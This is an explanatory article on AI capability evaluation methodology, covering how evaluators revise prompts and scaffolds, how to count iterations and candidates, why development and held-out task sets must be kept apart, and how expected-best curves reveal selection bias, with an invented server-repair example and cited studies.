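# Counting elicitation iterations and separating development tasks from held-out tasks in AI evaluation

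## Why evaluators revise prompts and scaffolds, and why the number of revisions matters

A capability evaluation tests what an artificial intelligence (AI) model can do. The evaluator gives the model a set of tasks, each with a rule for success, and reports the share it completed. AI developers run these tests before they release a model. Government institutes and independent organisations run their own, often to learn whether a model could help someone attack a computer network or could carry out long tasks without supervision. The results influence decisions about release, safeguards and further training.

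Evaluators often revise the instructions, tools and settings around a model and rerun the tasks, sometimes many times, before they report a score. The number of revisions is one sign of how hard they tried to find out what the model can do. It also affects how much readers can trust the score, because a team that keeps adjusting to the same tasks can raise the score without improving the model's performance on other tasks.

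### What surrounds the model

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. Before it can repair a faulty server, someone has to write its instructions, connect it to a command line, and decide how much of the earlier work it sees at each step and when it must stop. These prompts, tools, memory and control code make up the scaffold. Many papers from 2026 call it a harness, but the word is also used for evaluation software. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (January 2026) distinguishes the agent harness, or scaffold, which lets a model act, from the evaluation harness, which hands out tasks, records the runs and grades them. Anthropic points out that anyone who tests an agent tests the agent harness and the model together.

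A configuration is the complete set of prompt, scaffold and settings used to run a model. The settings include the temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is, the amount of reasoning the model does before it answers, and the limit on how much text it may produce. Configurations can be elaborate. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, lists prompts that encourage the model to break a task into parts, access to a Python interpreter or the internet, generating several answers and selecting the best, and having several copies of the model criticise one another. Changing any of these elements creates a new configuration, even though the model is the same.

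Elicitation is the work, done after training, of bringing out what a model can do, for example with better prompts, tools or settings. This is close to the definition in *Best Practice* (July 2026), guidance for outside evaluators from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union. The guidance builds on a draft that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released for comment in January 2026 with *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The draft calls the same work performance optimisation. METR (2024), a research organisation that tests models for dangerous autonomous abilities, also counts fine-tuning, a further round of training on a small amount of data, as elicitation.

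### Why a first attempt falls short

The first configuration usually understates the model's ability, often for mundane reasons. The model may give the right answer in a format that the grading program rejects, or stop halfway to ask for confirmation when nobody is there to give it. A bug in the scaffold may cut off the end of the instructions, or the task may require reading a web page when the model has no browser. Each of these is scored as a failure but is weak evidence about what the model can do.

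METR therefore asks evaluators to have someone read the transcript, the full record of a run, wherever the model missed the maximum score, and to make sure that the task, scoring, infrastructure or scaffold did not cause the shortfall. Experienced teams miss such causes too. Anthropic's model Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark in which an agent has to reproduce the results of published research. A researcher then found that the grader rejected "96.12" where it expected "96.124991…", that some task descriptions were ambiguous, and that some tasks involved chance, which made exact reproduction impossible. Anthropic reports that the score rose to 95% after the team fixed these bugs and moved to a less restrictive scaffold. Its guide does not separate the gain due to the repairs, which corrected the test, from the gain due to the new scaffold, which changed the configuration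 being tested.

### An invented evaluation with twenty revisions

Suppose a team wants to know how well a model can repair faults on servers. In each of the team's 50 tasks, the model gets a broken server and a description of the fault, and at the end a script checks whether the server works. The team runs the model once per task, with a short prompt, a command line and a limit of 30 commands. The model repairs 20 of the 50 servers, a score of 40%.

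The team reads the transcripts of the 30 failures. In several of them, the scaffold had cut off the end of a long fault description before passing it to the model. In others, the model was still working when it reached the command limit. So the team changes the configuration and scores it again on the same 50 tasks. An iteration is one such change, made or chosen based on earlier results. The first iteration passes on the whole fault description, the second raises the limit to 100 commands, and the third adds a tool for editing files. By then the team has made the obvious repairs. The eleventh iteration adds an instruction to check the mail log first, because two of the tasks the model keeps failing involve a mail server. The fifteenth and sixteenth merely reword the prompt. Some changes lower the score, and the team drops them.

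After twenty iterations, the team has scored twenty-one configurations, including the one it started with. Each one, kept or discarded, is a candidate, meaning a configuration the team scored and could have chosen. The team reports the highest score, 27 out of 50 machines, or 54%.

The revisions may have uncovered existing capability. The model could have repaired the seven extra machines all along, but a truncated description or a low limit prevented it. If so, the 40% score was an artefact of a poor set-up, and the final configuration would do about as well on fifty servers that nobody on the team had seen.

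The revisions may instead have fitted these 50 tasks in particular. The advice about the mail log helps with two mail servers and may waste commands on most other machines. The rewordings could have raised the score by luck alone. METR found that success on a task can vary a great deal between repeated runs with the same agent and prompt, even at temperature zero. An agent that repaired 27 machines with a reworded prompt might repair 24 on the next run, and the team kept that prompt because of the 27. Selection bias is the amount by which the best of several noisy scores exceeds the true performance of the chosen configuration. Its size depends on the number of candidates and how noisy the scores are.

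Both things probably happened. The transcripts help somewhat to separate them, because a reader can see the model using the part of the fault description it used to miss. They help little with identifying luck, because a lucky success looks like any other. A better check is to run the first and final configurations on new tasks of the same kind. Most of the 14-percentage-point gain should appear there too, allowing for sampling noise, if the revisions uncovered capability, but it should shrink or vanish if they fitted the old tasks.

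If the team had reported 40% after no revisions, a reader could suspect that the model can do much better. Twenty revisions weaken that suspicion, but the team scored all of them on the tasks that supply its final figure, which gave it twenty opportunities to fit those tasks. Making the same revisions on other tasks would have taken as much effort and removed most of that opportunity. A count of revisions is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which tasks the evaluators used to make them.

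### Development, validation and held-out tasks

The development set consists of the tasks whose results and transcripts evaluators may use to revise the configuration. They can read every failure, add a hint and try again as often as they like. In the invented evaluation, all 50 tasks served this purpose. METR calls this the dev set and suggests making additional tasks for a "train" set, so that the team can improve dev-set performance without overfitting, which means adapting the configuration to the peculiarities of particular tasks. The Network splits the development set into an exploratory set of a few items, for trying things out by hand, and a tuning set, for systematic work on prompts and parameters. Machine-learning papers use other names. In *Meta-Harness* (2026), where a coding agent repeatedly rewrites the harness, the tasks that score each candidate and supply the feedback are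 the search set. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), where one model builds a scaffold for another, they are the validation set.

In stricter usage, evaluators use a validation set only to choose among candidates, never to design them. The server team could have run its five best configurations on 30 further tasks and kept the winner without opening a single transcript. That would have tested the advice about mail logs on machines it wasn't written for. The winner's score on those 30 tasks would still reflect some luck, since the team picked it for that score, so it is the wrong number to report. *CHART* (2026), a study of search agents meant to work under many different harnesses, follows this logic. Its search produces a "validation champion", and its results give the champion's score on a separate test set. The Network has no special name for this role, and evaluators choose among candidates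 on the tuning set. The word "validation" can also mislead, because it doesn't always describe how people used the tasks. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) compares scaffolds on the "validation" tasks of GAIA, a benchmark for general-purpose assistants, where the word is just the name of a portion of the benchmark.

Evaluators use the held-out set only to score the final configuration, never to revise or choose one. METR calls this the test set and suggests starting with the non-public part of its task suite. The Network calls it the evaluation set and tells evaluators not to look at it during tuning. In *Meta-Harness*, the coding agent never sees test-set results. The builder model in *AI4AI at Test-Time* gets a small sample of cases to work with and one final run on the "hidden full set" named in its instructions. A set stops being held out once a team uses its results to revise or choose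 a configuration. If the server team ran its final configuration on fifty new machines, disliked the result, changed the prompt and ran it on them again, those machines would become part of the development set.

### Two opposite errors

An evaluator can underestimate a model by doing too little elicitation, or overestimate it by overfitting. The Network's guidance lists these as the two ways evaluations go wrong without effective elicitation.

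Safety evaluators have traditionally worried more about underestimating a model's capabilities than overestimating them. A developer that measures a score of 40% may conclude that the model is safely below a danger threshold and release it with light safeguards. More patient or skilled users may then find the configuration that the evaluators missed. The AI Security Institute gives this risk as the main reason for its work on elicitation. METR judges whether elicitation is sufficient by asking whether another team could rapidly and predictably improve the model's performance on the test tasks. How much elicitation is enough also depends on the purpose. The Network notes that elicitation need not aim at a model's upper limit. A firm choosing a model for customer service, for example, may care more about ordinary performance than about the best a specialist could extract.

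Overestimation can also lead a developer to hold back a model that poses no danger, and it makes comparisons between models unreliable. If one team reports 54% for its model after twenty revisions and another reports 40% for a different model after none, the gap may come entirely from the revisions. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* makes this criticism of published scores in general, which mix what the model can do with what the scaffold lets it do. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report on AI capabilities, goes further and argues that a capability claim that omits the elicitation conditions is only a claim about a testing configuration.

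One score can contain both errors, and they do not cancel out. Suppose the server team's final configuration would repair 47% of new machines, and a better scaffold that nobody tried would repair 65%. The reported 54% is then too high for the configuration and too low for the model. Further revision on the same 50 tasks might well bring the score closer to what the model can do, while overstating the configuration's performance even more. METR's *autonomy evals guide* says that its own elicitation procedure can err in either direction. The procedure may underestimate the model when a limitation that more work would easily remove never shows up as a specific failure. It may overestimate the model when evaluators excuse a failure as a technical mishap but the model could not have done the task.

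Organisations weigh the two risks differently. In 2024 METR did not consider keeping test tasks secret even from the developer an especially high priority, because models of the time were poorly equipped for long autonomous work, and a developer who wanted a low score could get one by neglecting elicitation, without knowing the tasks. METR still wanted evaluators to revise on one set of tasks and score on another. Two years later, the Network calls the failure to use separate data for revising and for reporting "one of the most common and consequential mistakes in capability elicitation". Revision has also become easier to automate since then. The server team had to read transcripts and think of twenty changes, whereas a system like the one in *Meta-Harness* can propose, score and revise candidates by itself for as long as the computing budget allows.

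## What counts as one iteration

An iteration is one change to the configuration that a person or program makes or chooses based on earlier results. Rerunning the tasks with the same prompt, scaffold and settings is not an iteration. Changes the team makes before it has any results are part of the starting configuration. When a coding agent reads the failures and rewrites the scaffold, its rewrites count in the same way as an engineer's.

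Researchers also use "iteration" to mean a whole round of automated search, a repeat of the same test, or a second attempt at one answer, so two projects that report "ten iterations" may have done very different amounts of work.

### Runs, samples, candidates and held-out scorings

A run is one pass of one configuration over a set of tasks. A repeated sample is another attempt at the same task under the same configuration. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends several attempts per task because they reduce uncertainty in the score and show how much it varies. Repeated samples do not count as iterations because they do not change the configuration.

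*Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares repeated sampling with revision under the same budget on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of 89 command-line tasks. One method attempted each task five times with a fixed harness, which counts as no iterations. Another also had a budget of five attempts per task, but a second agent rewrote the harness between passes through the tasks. This counts as four iterations, since the first of the five harnesses was the one it started with. In a third method, the model read a summary of its previous attempt and tried again with the same harness. This also counts as no iterations, because the model revised its answers but not the configuration.

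A candidate is a configuration that a team scored and could have chosen. The starting configuration is a candidate if the team would have reported it had nothing beaten it. *HERO* (2026), a study of automatic prompt and harness improvement for program-writing models, applied this rule in one of its searches, keeping the initial harness whenever no revision did better. A configuration scored only for comparison is not a candidate. *MESH-Harness* (2026), which assembles harnesses from interchangeable parts, similarly counts 40 new compositions and records its evaluations of reference harnesses separately.

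Scoring a configuration on the held-out set counts as one held-out scoring if the result reaches people or programs that can still change the configuration. If the server team from the invented evaluation changes its prompt after a held-out result and scores it again, it has made two held-out scorings, provided it can still make changes after the second. If the team had frozen the configuration before the first scoring, so that nobody could change it whatever the result, the count would be zero.

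### Four counts from one project

The server team made twenty changes and scored twenty-one candidates. Suppose it discarded eight of the changes and looked at the results after every run, twenty-one times in all. The numbers of changes, candidates and looks are nearly equal only because the team tested one change at a time. If it had run five of the new versions as a batch and read their scores together, it would still have scored twenty-one candidates but would have looked at results only seventeen times.

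The number of changes made is only a rough measure of effort, because one iteration can involve more work than another. *Automating the Design of Embodied Agent Architectures* (2026) compares three automatic methods for designing robot-control agents. One method ran ten iterations and the other two ran twenty, but all three used roughly the same amount of computation because each iteration of the first method included several experiments.

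A reader needs to know how many candidates were scored to judge selection bias. The server team reported the best of twenty-one noisy scores. It would have had the same twenty-one chances of getting a score that was high by luck if it had made all the changes in one afternoon without reading a transcript.

Discarded changes are the easiest to leave out of a report, so a list in which every change helped is probably incomplete. If a team listed only the changes it kept, its report would show twelve changes and thirteen candidates, and a reader would underestimate how many scores the team had chosen from.

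Adaptive reuse means scoring repeatedly on the same tasks when each new configuration depends on earlier scores. The number of times results reached a person or program that could act on them is relevant to adaptive reuse, but this count needs a note of what that person or program saw. In the searches run for *Harness-Delta Attribution* (Ding, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a coding agent could read the score and full transcript of every task in the search set, but received only one overall score per candidate from the validation set. The agent got results from both sets equally often but received far more information from the search set.

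### Hard cases

Suppose the server team, which started at a temperature of 1, decides in advance to try 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and keeps 0.5 because it scores highest. This is one iteration with five candidates, because the team made one change based on results. If 1 had scored highest, there would have been five candidates but no iterations. If the team had instead worked down from 1, choosing to try each lower value because of the previous score, the same five candidates would have involved four iterations. The team has five scores to choose from in every case, so a report that gave only the number of iterations would hide most of the selection.

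The team's first change stopped the scaffold from cutting off long fault descriptions. This counts as an iteration, even though it repaired a bug, because it changed what the model received and the team found the bug by reading failures. The repaired version is a new candidate. If an engineer had spotted the bug in the code before the first run, fixing it would not have counted. A repair to the grading script, such as the one Anthropic made when its grader rejected "96.12", is not an iteration because it changes the test rather than the configuration. After such a repair, the team should regrade every earlier candidate.

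Rewriting a whole prompt counts as one iteration and one candidate, even if the engineer changes ten things in it, because the team gets one new score and makes one decision to keep or drop the rewrite. The count understates the work, and the team can't tell from the score which of the ten changes mattered. The coding agent in *Meta-Harness* had this problem on a command-line benchmark. Two early candidates combined code repairs with prompt changes, and both did worse than the harness they came from. The agent suspected the prompt changes they shared, and tested the code repairs separately.

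Some parts of a successful bundle may not have helped. In *Agentic Harness Engineering* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026), an automated search improved a harness. On the benchmark's 30 hardest tasks, the starting harness scored 63.3% with only the new long-term memory added, and the complete package scored 53.3%. The gap of three tasks may be partly luck, but it is a reason to record the ten changes separately even when they count as one iteration.

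Suppose the team runs one configuration five times, repairs 22, 24, 24, 25 and 27 machines, and reports 27. It has made no iterations and has only one candidate, but it has still picked the luckiest of five scores. A count of configurations can't show this, so a record of iterations also has to list the runs. The team could honestly have reported the average, 24.4, or, if it said what the figure measured, the number of machines repaired in at least one of the five runs. After each search, *Automating the Design of Embodied Agent Architectures* ran the selected configuration three more times under identical settings to check for luck.

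The iteration count for a project and its task set has to include the changes made by everyone who tuned on those tasks. If two engineers start from the same configuration and independently make ten changes each, using the same fifty tasks, the project has twenty iterations, even though each engineer's notes show only ten changes. It has twenty-one candidates, including the starting configuration. If the engineers then merge their best ideas and score the result, that adds one iteration and one candidate.

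A change that the team considered but never ran is neither an iteration nor a candidate, because it produced no score. It can still matter if the team used earlier results to choose which changes to run. Fixing the configuration in advance is meant to address this problem.

### Counting an automated search

Ding and colleagues set out the standard loop for automated search in notation that fits most of these systems. The search starts by scoring a harness H₀. In each of N rounds, a proposer, usually a coding agent, reads the history of earlier harnesses, scores and transcripts and writes k new harnesses. The loop scores these on the search set and adds the results to the history. At the end, it picks the harness with the highest search-set score from everything it has scored, including H₀. The number of candidates is therefore

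candidates ≤ Nk + 1.

The number can be lower because the loop scores only proposals that pass a validity check. With S starting harnesses, the limit becomes Nk + S.

Papers on automated search usually call each round an iteration. Under the definition used here, each of the k proposals in a round is an iteration, because each is a change made in light of earlier results. A paper's count of N iterations therefore leaves out the starting harnesses and the factor k, which varies even within one system. On text classification, *Meta-Harness* ran 20 rounds of two proposals each, producing 40 new candidates. The search started from four kinds of existing harness, so if all of them could have won, the winner was chosen from at least 44 candidates. On mathematics problems, the same system produced 109 candidates in 40 rounds. When *HERO* ran *Meta-Harness* with three proposals per round, the computing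 budget ended the search after 4 to 11 rounds, or about 12 to 33 proposals.

The gap can be much wider. *HARBOR* (2026), which presents a system that searches over optional scaffold features, describes one run as having three iterations of two configurations each. Before the first iteration, the system had already scored 13 configurations: a starting one and twelve more spread across the possible settings. The run therefore had 19 candidates, which few readers would guess from "three iterations". It scored each candidate on only eight tasks, and the winner solved two.

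Sometimes a paper prominently reports only the round that produced the winning candidate. *A2Z GameSpec-Bench* (2026), a test of whether coding agents can build games from design documents, wrote its documents with a harness selected at iteration 8. The search allowed three proposals per round and up to 20 rounds, so it could have scored 24 new harnesses by the end of round 8. If it ran to its limit, the selected harness was also compared with up to 36 later ones.

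Even a full count of proposals can overstate the number of new candidates. *RobustSGPO* (2026), a study of how to control such searches, reports 2,700 attempts in one experiment, from 30 separate runs of 30 rounds with three proposals per round. Invalid proposals and retries count toward that total, so each run produced at most 90 new candidates. Each round can accept at most one proposal, so a list of accepted changes would have at most 30 entries per run. Lin and colleagues ran ten rounds, but in their published algorithm each round begins by scoring the harness from the previous round. Ten rounds therefore score the starting harness and nine revisions, and the loop ends before it scores the tenth revision.

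Some searches save money by scoring most candidates on only part of the task set. *Where Should the Evaluation Budget Go in LLM-Driven Agent Scaffold Evolution?* (2026) describes one that scores its first ten valid candidates on the whole search set and each later one on 60 tasks, a fifth of the set. The final selection narrows the candidates to 30, 15, 8 and then 1, using more tasks at each stage. A configuration dropped after partial scoring still counts as a candidate, because the choice to drop it was based on its score. Partial scores are noisier than full ones, so the record should give the number of tasks behind each score. The same study includes a comparison method that scores nothing and takes the last valid program, so it can change the scaffold dozens of times without making any choice based on a score.

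Repeating the whole search multiplies the count again. If a team runs the search five times from the same starting harness and reports the best result, it has chosen among as many as 5Nk + 1 candidates, even if the report describes only the winning search.

### A log that others can check

A reader can't verify a bare total. A log with one row for each candidate lets the reader recount, and apply a different definition if they prefer. For the server team, part of it might look like this:

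| No. | What changed | Why | Tasks and runs | Repaired | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Starting configuration | – | 50 development tasks, one run | 20 | – |
| 1 | Passed on the whole fault description | Transcripts showed descriptions cut off | Same | 23 | Yes |
| 2 | Raised the limit from 30 to 100 commands | Model still working when it reached the limit | Same | 25 | Yes |
| 11 | Added advice to check the mail log first | Two mail-server tasks kept failing | Same | 26 | Yes |
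| 12 | Asked for a written plan before the first command | Model jumped between explanations | Same | 24 | No |
| 15 | Reworded the prompt | No particular failure | Same | 27 | Yes |

The "why" column lets a reader distinguish row 1, which should help on any machine with a long fault description, from row 15, which is supported only by a score. Each row should also record which earlier version the new one came from, who made the change, and when the team saw the result. Otherwise, the two engineers' work and the weekend batch would look like one orderly sequence.

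The search in *Agentic Harness Engineering* keeps a log of this kind automatically. For every edit, the agent records the failures that prompted it, the suspected cause, the fix, and the tasks it expects the edit to repair or break. The next round compares the predictions with the results, and the system reverts edits that didn't work. Over nine comparisons, about a third of the repairs the agent predicted happened, roughly five times the rate for random guesses. The agent predicted only 11% of the tasks that got worse. A plausible reason in the log is therefore weak evidence that a change worked, so the log needs a separate column for the measured effect.

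Most of these columns match the Network's guidance from July 2026. The Network asks evaluators to document what they did differently in each iteration, why, and how the results changed, and to record the settings they tried and discarded and the reasons for the final choice. Evaluators should also keep the full logs of every run, with the model version, the settings and an identifier for the exact version of the code. An outsider can use those identifiers to check the count. If the team's table lists twenty-one candidates but the run logs contain twenty-six versions of the configuration, five are missing from the table. The check won't detect extra versions that someone ran without keeping logs.

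The Network also wants a tag on each run to show whether it was for debugging, development or the final test. In the server project, all twenty-one runs would carry the development tag, so a reader would see that the reported 54% came from a development run. The log should also name the task set, because the tag only describes a run's purpose, and a debugging run on test tasks still reveals test results.

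The guidance has no glossary entry for "iteration", and it does not recommend that evaluators report how many iterations they made or how often they saw results from each task set. Readers cannot work out either number from the published score alone, although a team that followed the guidance carefully would have the information to do so.

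## What a count of iterations says about elicitation effort

If a team extends the same search from 10 iterations to 40, the higher count means more effort. Counts from different teams are much weaker evidence of relative effort, because they don't show what the iterations contained. If one team reports 40 iterations and another reports 10, for two models tested on the same tasks, the first team did not necessarily try four times as hard.

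### Why the count is worth having

A count of iterations is very easy to record, and each iteration corresponds to something the team changed. An outsider can also check the count against the run logs, which nobody can do with a claim that the team "elicited the model thoroughly". Hours of work are another measure of effort, but people misremember them and nobody can audit them afterwards. Computing cost depends on the price of the model and the length of the tasks, so a team can spend more just because its tasks are longer.

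The count is most informative when it is very low. A team that made no revisions probably hasn't fixed the mundane faults that hold back most first configurations. The difference between 30 and 40 iterations is much harder to interpret.

### Equal counts, unequal effort

In the invented server evaluation, the first iteration gave the model the whole fault description, and the fifteenth reworded a prompt. Each adds one to the total. A team could reach 40 iterations just by rewording prompts and never find out that the scaffold was cutting off the model's instructions.

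The count also depends on the starting point. If the engineers had begun with full descriptions and a limit of 100 commands, they could have reached the same final configuration with two fewer iterations. Their report would show less effort for the same result, although the missing work had taken place on an earlier project. A low count from a team with a mature scaffold is therefore weak evidence that the team neglected elicitation.

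Skill also varies, and one experiment shows how much it can matter when the count is fixed. In *Harness Learning Enables Generalizable Test-Time Adaptation*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used one model, the proposer, to rewrite the harness of another, the solver. The solver itself never changed, and it answered questions that required facts from several documents. Each search ran for ten rounds with eight proposals per round, or 80 iterations. One proposer was an ordinary small model. Two others were the same model after reinforcement learning, which rewarded revisions whose harnesses scored well. In each round, the questions used for feedback and for scoring were the same for all proposers.

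After ten rounds, the untrained proposer's harnesses did worse on average than its starting harness on two of the three benchmarks. The trained proposers finished ahead of the untrained one on all three. If a report gave only "80 iterations", readers could not tell whether the search had improved the harness or made it worse.

The experiment also varied what the reviser knew when making each change. Zhang and colleagues had a trained proposer write 80 revisions of the starting harness, using feedback on that harness alone. On the MuSiQue benchmark, these revisions answered 15% of the test questions on average, barely more than the starting harness. Even the best of the 80, chosen using the test scores, reached only 24%. When the same proposer made 80 proposals over ten rounds, with each round building on the harness chosen in the previous one, the final harnesses averaged 27%. The two procedures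 did not use equal amounts of computation or feedback, so the gap can't be attributed to the feedback alone. But both made 80 proposals, so the number of proposals would have been a poor guide to how far either search got.

### The expected-best curve

A single total also doesn't show how the score depended on the number of attempts. Machine-learning researchers train a model many times with different settings and usually report only the best result. For these experiments, *Show Your Work* (Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues, 2019) proposed reporting the expected best score from n attempts, for every n up to the number actually made. Plotting that score against n gives the expected-best curve. Dodge and colleagues gave an exact formula for the curve, which earlier researchers had approximated by repeated random resampling, and the formula needs no further experiments.

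The method assumes that the researcher draws each set of settings at random, without looking at earlier scores. In elicitation, n is therefore the number of candidates, not iterations.

To calculate the curve, take the B scores the team actually obtained and sort them from lowest, x₁, to highest, x_B. Imagine drawing n of them at random and putting each one back before the next draw. The best of the n is no higher than xᵢ only if every draw lands among the lowest i scores, which has probability (i/B)ⁿ. The probability that the best is exactly the i-th score is that figure minus the corresponding one for i − 1. Multiplying each score by its probability and adding up gives the estimate:

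expected best of n = Σ xᵢ × [(i/B)ⁿ − ((i − 1)/B)ⁿ], summed over i = 1 to B.

Suppose the server team has two scaffolds, A and B, and tries five random combinations of prompt, temperature and command limit with each. On the 50 development tasks, scaffold A repairs 20, 22, 23, 25 and 30 machines. Scaffold B repairs 25, 25, 26, 26 and 27.

For one draw, the expected best is just the average, 24.0 for A and 25.8 for B. For two draws from A there are 25 possible ordered pairs. The higher score is 20 in one of them, 22 in three, 23 in five, 25 in seven and 30 in nine, so the estimate is

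(1×20 + 3×22 + 5×23 + 7×25 + 9×30) / 25 = 25.8.

The rest follow in the same way:

| Configurations tried | Scaffold A, expected best | Scaffold B, expected best |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24.0 | 25.8 |
| 2 | 25.8 | 26.2 |
| 3 | 26.9 | 26.4 |
| 4 | 27.7 | 26.6 |
| 5 | 28.2 | 26.7 |

A team should expect to do better with B if it has time to try only one or two configurations, and with A if it has time for three or more. Readers who saw only the two best scores, 30 and 27, would not learn that A's lead depends on trying several configurations.

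The last entry for A is 28.2, although the team got a 30 in its five draws. The formula allows the same score to come up twice, so some of the sets of five it averages over leave out the 30. Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, proved that this makes the estimate too low on average whenever n is more than one and the scores vary. Their alternative averages the best score over all sets of n different results, which removes the bias and gives 30 in the example. In one of their simulations, with 25 trials per model, the original formula ranked the worse of two text classifiers first, on average, once n reached 20.

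The original authors accepted the proof but kept their recommendation. In *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum*, Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2021) ran 100 real trials for each of two models and drew thousands of smaller experiments of 15 to 30 trials from them. The unbiased formula picked the worse model more often because its results varied more between the small experiments. The original formula is therefore a reasonable default for comparing two methods, but it is less suitable for stating how certain the estimate is. Tang and colleagues used resampling to build 95% intervals from it and found that, by n = 20, they contained the true value only about 70% of the time.

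### Comparing two methods at equal numbers of trials

The crossover in the invented table also occurs in real experiments. Dodge and colleagues ran 50 random trials each of a simple statistical classifier (logistic regression) and a small neural network, grading the sentiment of film reviews. The simple classifier had the higher expected score with fewer than ten trials, but the neural network overtook it with more. Two papers could therefore have correctly reached opposite conclusions if one used five trials per method and the other used fifty.

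They also used the curve in reverse, to estimate how much search a published score would have taken. For one well-known question-answering model, random search needed 55 trials, about 18 days of computing on a graphics processor, before the expected best score matched the published one. The original paper had described neither the tuning nor the computing it required. Such omissions were common. In a sample of fifty papers from a 2018 language-processing conference, 10% gave the number of trials.

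We can still draw some conclusions when budgets are unequal. Dodge and colleagues point out that if the method with the smaller budget wins, giving it more trials won't reverse the result. If the method with the larger budget wins, the cause may be the method, the budget or both. For the two teams with 40 and 10 iterations, a higher score from the team with 10 would therefore tell us more, provided the lead is too large to be luck.

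Matching the number of trials isn't enough to make a comparison fair. Two methods can have different settings to search over, and people who have used one of them for years already know which ranges work. Dodge and colleagues doubt that this experience can be measured, and they recommend the curve for reporting what researchers did, without claiming that it equalises anything. The same difficulty arises when an evaluator tests a new model in a scaffold that engineers have spent two years adapting to the previous model.

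Hand-made revisions also break the formula's assumption of random draws. The server team arrived at its twentieth configuration only through what it learned from the first nineteen. If the team put its twenty-one scores into the formula, the calculation would treat the last configuration as one the team might have tried first. The team can still plot its best score so far after each change, but the plot describes only one search and can't show what another search of the same length would have found. To estimate that, several people or programs would each have to start afresh from the same configuration, and the team would have to average the results of whole searches. Zhang and colleagues did this on a small scale by running each question-answering search four times.

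### When the curve goes flat, or keeps rising

Evaluators tend to stop when new revisions no longer help, but a curve can flatten for reasons other than the model reaching its limit. One reason is the formula for the expected-best curve, which can never exceed the highest score obtained and so has to level off as n grows. Wrongly extending scaffold A's curve from five trials to twenty would give 29.9 machines, and the formula could never give more than 30, although twenty real trials might well include a 33. Dodge and colleagues accordingly make no claim about budgets larger than the one used. Levelling off is some evidence of the model's limit when it happens early and many different configurations have scored close to the maximum, but little evidence when a single high score determines the end of the curve.

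With successive revisions, a curve also goes flat when the reviser runs out of good ideas. This happened in the second half of the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, which used Reasoning Gym, a collection of automatically generated puzzles, with proposers built from one small model. Each proposer suggested one revision in each of five rounds and kept it only if it raised the score on 25 development questions. On Caesar ciphers, where the solver has to decode shifted letters, the starting harness scored 0. One trained proposer reached only 0.07 after five revisions. Another, with the same solver, starting harness and number of revisions, reached 1.00. An evaluator who saw only the first search would have concluded that the solver could barely decode ciphers.

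Even if several searches stall at the same score, a higher score may still be possible. On a puzzle about placing queens on a chessboard, the starting harness scored 0.80, and none of four proposers improved on that in five rounds. In a separate test, the best of eight harnesses written by a larger model solved every question. The four proposers were versions of the same small model, which may be why they all got stuck at the same score. Two engineers from the same team could also share a blind spot.

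The shape of the curve also depended on who was revising and on the kind of task. When the puzzles came in varied formats, the average development score across 24 puzzle types changed as follows:

| Proposer | Starting harness | After 1 revision | After 5 revisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.38 | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| Trained on examples of good revisions | 0.38 | 0.54 | 0.72 |
| Same, then reinforcement learning on single revisions | 0.38 | 0.69 | 0.74 |

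The last proposer made most of its gain in its first revision, while the second needed all five rounds to get nearly as far. If both searches had stopped after one revision, they would have produced very different estimates of the same solver's ability. Half of the 24 puzzle types were added to the test partly because the trained proposers had already done well on them, so the table is better evidence of the shape of the curves than of how much training helps in general.

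Gains on document questions continued for more rounds, with the first round producing only one third to two thirds of the trained proposers' ten-round improvement. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from the starting harnesses. The puzzle harness made a single call to the solver, and a typical first revision let the solver write and run code, which was a large change with no obvious next step. The document harness already searched twice and summarised what it found, so later rounds could adjust how far it searched, what it passed on and when it searched again. If they are right, a more developed scaffold can take more revisions before it stops improving, contrary to the expectation that a good starting point needs few. The explanation remains a conjecture, because the two experiments also differed in training, in the number of proposals per round and in the rule for keeping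 a revision.

A curve that keeps rising is no more reliable as a sign that the evaluator should continue, because luck and overfitting can both raise the best score. Zhang and colleagues scored the final puzzle harnesses on 75 further questions per puzzle type that the proposers never saw. The reinforcement-trained proposer in the table averaged 0.73 on these, against 0.74 on the development questions, so hardly any of its score depended on the specific questions used for tuning. For a proposer with additional training on sequences of revisions, the average fell from 0.71 on the development questions to 0.65 on the held-out ones. An evaluator could not have told from the development scores alone which of the two was more reliable.

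### METR and o1-preview

In 2024 METR had to decide when to stop testing o1-preview and o1-mini, a new kind of model that OpenAI (2024) had trained to work through a long chain of reasoning before answering. METR found that neither model exceeded the best public model it had already evaluated, but said it could not confidently put an upper bound on their capabilities.

METR's reasons for thinking its score understated the models' ability did not depend on how many revisions it had made. The models' reasoning and planning looked strong to people who read the transcripts. A small amount of iteration on the scaffold had raised performance substantially, and many of the remaining failures still looked fixable. Performance was still rising steeply when METR's access ended, so the measured score was closer to a lower bound than to an estimate of the models' ability. A reader who saw only the comparison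 with the earlier public model would have missed this, and one who saw only a small iteration count could not have told whether the search was short because little remained to be fixed or because time ran out.

METR's rules for when to stop iterating are based on which failures remain. In AXRP's *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes* (2024), a podcast interview, METR's founder describes a protocol in which the evaluator runs the test tasks only after making sure that no spurious failures, those caused by the set-up and not by the model, remain on the development tasks. In its written guidance, METR also asks for a good-faith effort to improve real weaknesses on the development set. METR uses the term "tradeoffs" for failures that an evaluator could reasonably class as either spurious or real. One option for these is to work on the development set until at least the five most important types have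 been addressed, and then count any that occur on the test tasks as real.

This kind of rule is harder to apply than a target of 40 iterations, because someone has to read the failures and judge their causes, and two people may disagree about which ones are spurious or where one type ends and the next begins. But it adjusts to the starting point. A team with a good scaffold may satisfy it after three revisions, while a team that still finds truncated instructions in its transcripts has not satisfied it, even after rewording its prompt forty times. By METR's description, the elicitation of o1-preview had not satisfied it either, since so many of the failures still looked fixable.

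## How choosing the best of many configurations inflates a score

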